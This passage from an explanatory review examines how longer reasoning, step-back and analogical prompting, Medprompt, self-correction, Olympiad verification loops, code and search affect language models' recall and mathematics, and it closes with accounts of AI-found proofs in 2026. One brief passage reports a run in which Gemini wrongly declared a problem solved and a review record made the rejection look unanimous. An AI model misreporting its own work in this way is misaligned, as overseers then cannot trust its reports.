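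They made the models reason for longer by raising the developer's setting for reasoning effort, allowing more reasoning tokens, or adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, depending on the model. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no effect on any test. GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when its limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but at the lower limit it often ran out of tokens before finishing.

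Longer reasoning often made wrong answers more common. Most of the models could reply "I don't know", but several did so less often when they reasoned for longer. Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-20b's error rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, the model's reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by details it had made up, and the date was wrong. Longer reasoning reduced errors in two models, mostly because they declined more often.

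Majority voting, which takes the most common of up to 15 answers, had a similar effect. It reduced wrong answers in all five models tested, mainly because the models abstained more. Accuracy rose consistently only in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA.

These results are consistent with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues' main experiment compared long reasoning with short. Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with little or no reasoning and then with more, and most of them improved. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with reasoning off (or, for the GPT-5 models, at its minimum) and with a modest amount of reasoning.

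| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

On average, the models used only about 200 to 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. A short stretch of reasoning seems to bring out most of the stored facts that reasoning can reach. The remaining questions mostly need facts that the model lacks or stores too weakly, and further reasoning gives it more chances to settle on a guess. The two small Qwen models gained nothing on SimpleQA, presumably because they store few of the facts it tests.

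Accuracy can also rise simply because a model attempts more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 42% of the SimpleQA questions without reasoning and 71% with it, but the share of its answers that were right rose only from about 30% to 32%. Most of its gain therefore came from answering more often. GPT-5 did improve its recall. It answered 45% of the questions at minimal effort and 56% with more reasoning, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 45% to 74%.

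The switch also may not stop the reasoning, especially on open-ended questions like these, as Lei and colleagues found. If some models still wrote out reasoning in their visible replies, the true effect of reasoning is larger than the table suggests.

*MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on questions about a supplied text. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B rose from 90.75% at low effort to 94.25% at medium effort, then fell to 92.67% at high effort.

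### "Think step by step" as a reminder

A prompt might still help a reasoning model that reasons badly about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models and tested them on two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on the MATH benchmark. The table shows accuracy without and with the added words.

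| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 / 12.8 | 7.4 / 7.6 | 64.9 / 64.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1 / 56.1 | 28.0 / 28.7 | 85.8 / 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 / 61.2 | 30.7 / 32.0 | 80.9 / 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 / 91.5 | 57.0 / 58.1 | 90.4 / 91.6 |

Recall improved in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.8 points. On MATH, accuracy fell slightly in the three open models, though only Olmo's drop was statistically significant, and rose by a statistically significant 1.2 points in GPT-5.2. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the added words help with recall but not with mathematics, which is true of the open models but overlooks GPT-5.2. They argue that because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, the models already reason about those subjects as well as they can, but not about facts. This is plausible, but the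 gains are too small to be much evidence either way.

Removing the reasoning had a much larger effect than adding the reminder. When Ma and Hewitt forced the open models to skip reasoning, recall fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 15 points on TriviaQA and 55 on MATH. Reasoning helped this model far more with mathematics than with recall, as expected if mathematics needs written intermediate results as well as stored facts.

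Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, rewarding it for right answers. Its score on the TriviaQA test rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which the training did not include, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, which suggests that the training improved the model's use of facts it already stored. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much more obscure, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The results suggest that a model without this training leaves some of its stored knowledge unused, and that a short reminder recovered only a small part of that knowledge. The training itself is not a scaffold, because it changes the weights.

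### Asking for the principle first

Before reasoning models became common, several researchers tried to improve recall by having the model write down relevant knowledge before solving the problem. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced step-back prompting, which uses one prompt to get the general principle behind the question and a second to have the model solve the question using that principle. Both include a worked example.

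One of their questions asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume increases eightfold. The principle is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Since n and R do not change, pressure is proportional to T/V, so it falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its old value. Google's PaLM 2-L made a mistake partway through an ordinary chain of thought but answered correctly once it had written down the law.

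The table shows accuracy on the high-school physics and chemistry questions in MMLU, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Subject | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | Physics | 66.4 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
| PaLM 2-L | Chemistry | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Physics | 51.9 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
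| Llama 2 70B | Chemistry | 55.7 | 64.1 | 66.7 |

Step-back prompting improved most on an ordinary chain of thought in PaLM 2-L. GPT-4 did almost as well with the chain of thought alone, perhaps because it already recalled the principles without being asked. The tests are also small, and on the 151 physics questions, PaLM 2-L's 8-point gain over a chain of thought comes to about 12 questions. On GSM8K, where the principles are as simple as addition, step-back prompting scored 84.3% and a chain of thought 84.4%.

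The largest gain in the paper, 27 points, is on TimeQA, a test of facts about particular periods, such as which school someone attended in the autumn of 1954. The model first asks about the person's whole education and then picks out the right period. But part of that gain came from passages retrieved by a search system, which alone raised the score from 41.5% to 57.4%. Adding step-back questions raised it to 68.7%. These results show that a broader question is a good search query, but they don't measure how much the prompt improves recall from the weights.

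### Asking for a similar solved problem first

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced analogical prompting, in which the model writes its own worked examples. A single prompt tells it to recall three to five relevant problems, solve each and then solve the original.

For example, six crew members, including two pilots, receive three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the question is how likely both pilots are to get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls and marbles without putting them back. It then applied the same method to the pilots and got 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

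On MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 33.0% with the question alone, 33.9% with a request for steps, 34.9% with five fixed examples and 37.3% with examples it wrote itself. PaLM 2 did about as well with its own examples (34.8%) as with the fixed ones (34.3%). On GSM8K, both models scored about 1 point higher with their own examples than with fixed ones. Asking GPT-3.5 for steps raised its score only slightly, so it was probably already reasoning unprompted, and these gains are weak evidence of the full effect of written steps.

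The benefit of having a model write its own examples depends on what it can already do, because a model that has not learned to solve a type of problem cannot write a good example of it. Yasunaga and colleagues compared this method with giving the model examples looked up in the GSM8K training set. A weak early GPT-3 model scored 9% with its own examples and 11% with the looked-up ones. A much stronger version scored 61% with its own examples and 57% with the looked-up ones.

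*Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether relevant examples help by reminding the model of the right method. It did this by asking GPT-3.5 for irrelevant examples instead. On GSM8K, the model scored 71.5% after recalling relevant problems and 75.3% after writing about biology, with questions such as how photosynthesis works. On MATH, it scored 33.3% with relevant problems and 36.3% with random maths problems. Relevant examples gave the highest score only on a selection of BIG-Bench Hard tasks, at 63.2% compared with 61.9% for the next best.

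Qin and colleagues found that the model often gave wrong solutions to the relevant problems it generated, since these tended to be as hard as the question. They checked 50 relevant MATH examples and found that 62% had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random ones. They then put the examples into a new prompt with answers by GPT-4. This raised the MATH score from 37.0% to 44.4% for relevant examples, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% for random ones. They stress that accuracy matters more than relevance, but their figures suggest that relevance helps on harder problems once the examples are right. However, GPT-4's answers come from outside the weaker model, so the improved prompt adds knowledge as well as helping with recall.

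### Medprompt

Medprompt, designed at Microsoft, is the best-known case of a scaffold that beat models trained for a specialist subject. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes its three techniques. First, software finds training questions similar to each exam question and puts them in the prompt as examples. Second, the examples include reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier, when the researchers gave it the training questions with their correct answers. Third, GPT-4 answers the exam question several times with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is used.

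Medprompt raised GPT-4's score by 9 points on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4 became the first system to score above 90%. It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system, Google's Med-PaLM 2. To avoid fitting the prompt to the test, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each test's questions until they had finished designing the prompt. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest.

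Nori and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 already had deep specialist abilities that a good prompt could bring out. Those abilities may well account for much of the gain, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because the prompt also includes solved medical questions chosen for their similarity to the one being asked. An example about the same disease could contain the fact the model needs. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that all three of the prompt's techniques contributed significantly to the MedQA score, so some of the gain does come from the solved questions. An instruction to recall a principle or a similar problem adds no outside facts.

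### From trivia to theorems

Recalling a theorem to solve a maths problem resembles the harder direction in the trivia experiments. A question such as "What does Stokes' theorem state?" goes from the name to the content, but a maths problem usually describes a situation and leaves the solver to find the theorem that fits. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise the answers to reversed questions in a multiple-choice test even when they could not produce them, and that reasoning helped more in this direction. Having the model briefly list candidate theorems may therefore help for the same reason that listing kings helped with Nepal. However, a misremembered theorem can make the rest of the solution wrong, just as an invented fact can.

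Limits on recall matter less for theorems than for arbitrary facts, because a model that can't recall a theorem may be able to derive it or test a half-remembered version on a simple case. Li deliberately left out questions that a model could answer by rule, so the test measured only facts that have to be stored. For example, knowing that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025 leaves about nine bits of uncertainty about the year, which reasoning cannot remove. Longer reasoning could therefore keep helping on mathematics after it has stopped helping on trivia, and a flat curve on SimpleQA is weak evidence that the curve would also be flat on theorem-based tests.

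However, recalling the right theorem can help only if the model is able to use it. Zheng and colleagues read the wrong answers that PaLM 2-L gave on physics questions with step-back prompting. In more than 90% of them, the model had stated the right principle and then made a mistake in using it, usually in the reasoning or the mathematics. These were high-school principles, which a large model should recall easily, so the share would probably be lower for obscure university theorems. Yasunaga and colleagues looked at 50 problems that a model got wrong on GSM8K and MATH with analogical prompting. In 28 of them, the model had first written relevant examples with correct solutions. Both results agree with the small effect of printing theorems in the prompt on TheoremQA.

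## Repeated checking and external tools

A model can state the right principle and still misapply it, as PaLM 2-L did on physics questions. Checking the work might catch such mistakes. The same model can recheck its answer, which adds computation but no new information, or an external tool such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker can do part of the work or test the result. Many recent systems do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

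### Self-correction in 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each of four models solved.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
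| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The figures for the last three models come from 200 questions, so GPT-4 got 13 fewer right after the two rounds. Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised either model's score above that of its first answers.

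GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave 9 bags and $18. When it reviewed its work, it found the mistake and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out $75, but on review it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed its answer to a wrong one.

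Earlier studies had found large gains from self-correction, but the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop the loop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. The rule gives away information about the answer. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, each further round reveals that the model's last choice was wrong.

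Huang and colleagues also compared methods that use the same amount of computation. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem for two rounds, they produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the benefit of debate probably came from having several attempts, not from the criticism.

A vague first prompt can also make revision look useful. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the words at the start, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

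### A checking loop at the Mathematical Olympiad

Two years later, a loop of the same general kind worked much better with stronger models. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems, each of which requires a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model at a time, with web search, code and all other tools switched off. Their procedure has six steps:

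1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells the model to report a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution.
3. A new prompt makes the model act as an Olympiad grader. It checks every step and lists the problems without trying to repair them.
4. The model can then review this list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution, which goes back to step 3.
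6. The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. It rejects a solution if serious problems remain after many rounds.

The grading prompt separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete. Its example of a critical error is the inference from A > B and C > D to A − C > B − D. (Since 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would give 2 > 4.) The model must ignore everything that depends on a critical error, but after a gap it assumes the conclusion is true and continues.

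Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem. The evaluation group MathArena had tested the same models by sampling 32 solutions per problem, letting the model choose the best one and having people mark it.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the checking loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

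Five out of six is 83.3%, although the paper gives 85.7%. The improvement is large, but Huang and Yang don't say how many runs they needed, so the comparison doesn't control for computation. Even a solution that passes the first time requires at least seven calls to the model: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it.

Some of the gain probably came from extra reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 per call, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first draft. The second step gave it a new budget, and the drafts consistently improved. A school word problem fits easily within one call, so the token limit was not a constraint in the GSM8K experiments of 2023.

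The checking also differed, because a long proof gives a checker individual steps to test, whereas checking a short word problem amounts to solving it again. Repeated checks can be much more reliable than one if their mistakes are independent. If a flawed proof had a 30% chance of passing each check, it would pass all five only 0.24% of the time. But if the model accepts the same bad step every time, five checks are hardly better than one. Huang and Yang found that the checker seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

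A single round of checking helped much less on the IneqMath inequalities. Sheng and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own solutions to 40 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fully correct solutions rose from 17 (43%) to 19 (48%), which could easily be chance.

The token limit seems to have mattered far more. On the full set of 200 problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the same model got only 6.0% fully correct and reached the right final answer on 7.0%. It probably ran out of tokens on most of the problems. Raising the limit helped it at first, but the benefit levelled off at around 20,000 tokens. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% whether its limit was 5,000 or 40,000 tokens.

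### Did the Olympiad models already have the knowledge?

In their first experiments, Huang and Yang hinted that Gemini should use induction on one problem and coordinates on another. They later solved both without hints, using more computation. The prompts were then the same for every problem and contained no information about the answers, so whatever the models knew about the solutions came from their weights. Zhao and colleagues' ceiling therefore applies, and the result is consistent with it but shows that the scores of 21% to 38% were far below it.

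Olympiad problems are also nearly self-contained. In the first problem of 2025, a line is sunny if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. The task is to find how many of n lines can be sunny if together they must pass through every point (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1. When n is 3 there are six such points, and three sunny lines cover them: y = x, x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5. Every definition is in the question, and the hard part is proving that certain numbers of sunny lines are impossible.

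A university contest is a better test of the claim that missing knowledge limits scores. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, which covers undergraduate algebra, analysis, geometry and combinatorics. The model scored 57.7% alone. With the loop it scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants.

The model lost 42.3 points without the loop and 5.5 with it. Checking cannot recover points lost because the model neither stored a theorem nor could derive it, so such theorems explain at most 5.5 of the lost points. At least for a strong reasoning model on a standard undergraduate mathematics syllabus, low scores can evidently be due almost entirely to poor use of what the model stores.

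Missing knowledge also doesn't seem to explain the one failure at the Olympiad. Problem 6 is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer, but 2,112 are enough. It wrongly assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, when a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. All three models failed this problem even with the loop.

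### Letting a computer do the calculation

A calculator or code interpreter addresses a different weakness. Program-aided prompting, in which the model usually adds comments that explain its program's steps, is nearly the same method as program of thoughts. Both date from November 2022. For the Brownian motion problem, the model might write:

```python
from math import erf, sqrt
variance = 2**2 * 1 + 1      # W(1) + W(2) = 2W(1) + D
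z = 2 / sqrt(variance)
print((1 - erf(z / sqrt(2))) / 2)
```

The program prints about 0.1855, so the model no longer has to work out the area under the bell curve in text. But it still has to get the variance right. If it makes the mistake described earlier and sets the variance to 3, the program prints 0.1241 instead.

This division of labour fits the earlier comparisons, in which Python helped GPT-4o mini with large numbers but added only 8.6 points to GPT-4's score on TheoremQA. Accurate arithmetic helps even less with proofs. Sheng and colleagues found logical gaps in an average of 85.0% of the models' solutions to inequality problems and unjustified generalisation from examples in 59.7%, but miscalculations in only 6.8%.

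A program can also check an answer. Aojun Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (2023) with a version of GPT-4 that could run Python. The model solved 69.7% of the MATH problems. Prompting it to verify each answer with code, and to correct the solution if the check failed, raised the score to 73.5%. Voting among several attempts, with more weight for verified answers, raised it to 84.3%.

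The prompt therefore added 3.8 points and the voting another 10.8, so most of the improvement over the plain code interpreter required repeated attempts. Earlier GPT-4 results on MATH were much lower, but the interpreter's own contribution is harder to isolate because OpenAI had also trained this version to use code.

A program can catch errors that a model misses when reviewing its own text, because some checks don't repeat the original reasoning. For the equation x² + 2x = i, a program can substitute the proposed solutions and check whether the result is i. This catches a wrong solution wherever the slip occurred in the derivation. The check is weaker when the model has misread the question, since the program will probably contain the same misreading.

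Huang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2023. They recommended outside feedback wherever it is available, such as error messages from running code, results from a search engine, or a verifier trained on good data.

### Looking up what the model doesn't know

Search can supply facts that the weights lack. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require finding obscure, interconnected information. When the model could search, giving it more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. It declined the rest. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from about 71% to 87%.

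Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest. Its accuracy did not change, but wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Extra reasoning helped only when the model had new information to work on, for example when it could use one search result to choose the next query.

The experiment doesn't involve mathematics, but it suggests when a search engine would help on a theorem-based test. A model that doesn't know a definition could look it up, and longer reasoning could then help the model apply it. If the model already knows the theorem and misuses it, searching is unlikely to help more than including the theorem in the prompt did.

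### From Olympiad problems to research

By late 2026, AI systems were producing new mathematics. The November article *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) lists a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the results from a ten-day period.

Many of the systems behind such work repeat the same cycle as the Olympiad loop. *Danus* (2026), which introduces one such system, observes that most agents for research mathematics generate a proof, verify it and revise it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which has separate parts for generating, verifying and revising, with taking this approach from Olympiad problems to research.

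Other systems add tools to the cycle. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises the proof and can run code and search the web. A council of three models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, advises it, and another agent can run calculations in specialised algebra software. The process ends when the system accepts a proof or runs out of rounds, money or time.

The best measurement of what such a system adds to a fixed model comes from Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. AI Beat (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% alone on FrontierMath Tier 4, and that the system built on it scored 29 percentage points more. AI Beat credits the whole gain to scaffolding, meaning parallel lines of work, reviewing agents and repeated revision. But the system also used far more computation and can use DeepMind's specialised tools AlphaProof, for formal proofs, and AlphaEvolve, for searching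 through algorithms. The gain therefore reflects the scaffolding, computation and tools together. It still shows that the model alone was far from using everything it stored, even on extremely hard mathematics.

Extra checks do not always make a review more reliable. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved, and three models reviewed the proof. Gemini and GPT found real flaws. The rejection recorded for Claude was a technical error, but the stored record made the verdict look unanimous.

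Repeated revision can also lead an agent into a dead end. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) warns that when an agent struggles to prove a step, it may keep adding conditions and arguments to save the route it first chose, producing a long chain of reasoning that people find hard to follow. The paper proposes an agent that looks for counterexamples to the key steps early on.

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids both kinds of doubt about the final proof. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains, agents may plan, retrieve and repair, but only the assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, determines whether a formal proof is accepted. The assistant's error messages also show the agents where a proof fails. But the kernel doesn't choose a problem or come up with an argument, and people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

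### A proof about class groups

On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but some other number systems lack this property. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. This system belongs to a family called the imaginary quadratic fields. Each has a finite group, the class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

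Cohen and Lenstra predicted that, for every odd prime ℓ, the average number of class-group elements that give the identity when added to themselves ℓ times is 2. Davenport and Heilbronn had proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, nobody had even shown that the average is bounded.

Cogentic, the system that found the proof, runs many copies of an internal version of Gemini 4. The fullest account is 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A coordinator divides the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. Some reviewers attack each draft separately, while others compare drafts to find shared mistakes. All the reviewers treat every step as false until it has a rigorous proof. The system keeps a ledger of dead ends and of intermediate results that survive review, even when the rest of the draft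 fails.

The key idea is short enough to show. An element x counts if 5x = 0, an equation that contains five copies of x. Cogentic paired x with a second element y and used two equations instead:

2x = y and 2y = −x.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. Each new equation involves only three elements, counting repeats, like the equation 3x = 0 in the case mathematicians had already solved. Counting the solutions exactly was still hard, and Cogentic dealt with this by using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of moving systems.

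The proof bears directly on whether stored knowledge limits what a model can do. Nobody had proved this theorem before, so Gemini can't have memorised a proof. It must have stored a great deal of number theory, but it derived the new result through reasoning and a huge amount of computation. A model can derive a theorem that isn't stored in its weights from knowledge that is, but it can't derive a fact like someone's birthday this way.

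### Credit for the model, the tools and the people

Accounts of the Cohen–Lenstra work differ somewhat on the role of Carlo Pagano, the mathematician who worked with the system. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic produced the discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. 新智元 describes a more independent system that first reduced the known upper bound, then proved that the average is bounded, and reached the exact value after the research team pushed it to go further. Pagano understood the central idea only after studying the finished argument.

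Both accounts are consistent with the people choosing the goal and the system finding the proof. Pagano's clearest mathematical contribution came afterwards, when he turned Cogentic's argument into a general method for every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. Cogentic then used the method to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to write a second paper, which shows that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. Pagano also worked with Aletheia 2, which improved the best upper bound for the prime 7. He had earlier co-written the original Aletheia paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

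Cogentic translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean after it had finished the proofs in ordinary language. Lean therefore confirmed the theorems but played little part in their discovery, since the model and its reviewing agents had already found the arguments. Neither account reports whether the agents used code or a search engine. Neither compares Cogentic with a single copy of Gemini 4, so it is unclear how much the system of provers and reviewers added to the model.

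The amount of human input varies widely between projects. In November, Google Research posted six papers by Cogentic on problems in number theory, game theory and other fields. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that the system started from the problem statements and that no mathematician took part. This is an exception to VentureBeat's general claim that people still supply the initial strategies.

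*Golod–Shafarevich for arithmetic surfaces* (2026) describes a more equal collaboration. The mathematicians worked intensively for five days with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and several copies of Aletheia, and say that both they and the AI contributed essential parts of the argument.

For *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematics in the first version. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it, repeated the computations and drafted the manuscript. The human author then checked the paper line by line and rewrote most of it. The author also has AI-generated proofs for four harder cases but wants to understand and verify them before publishing, so human reading is now the slowest step.

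A system can also do a great deal of work without supplying the main ideas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Claude filled in every step in a form that a computer could check, using only Lean's three standard axioms.
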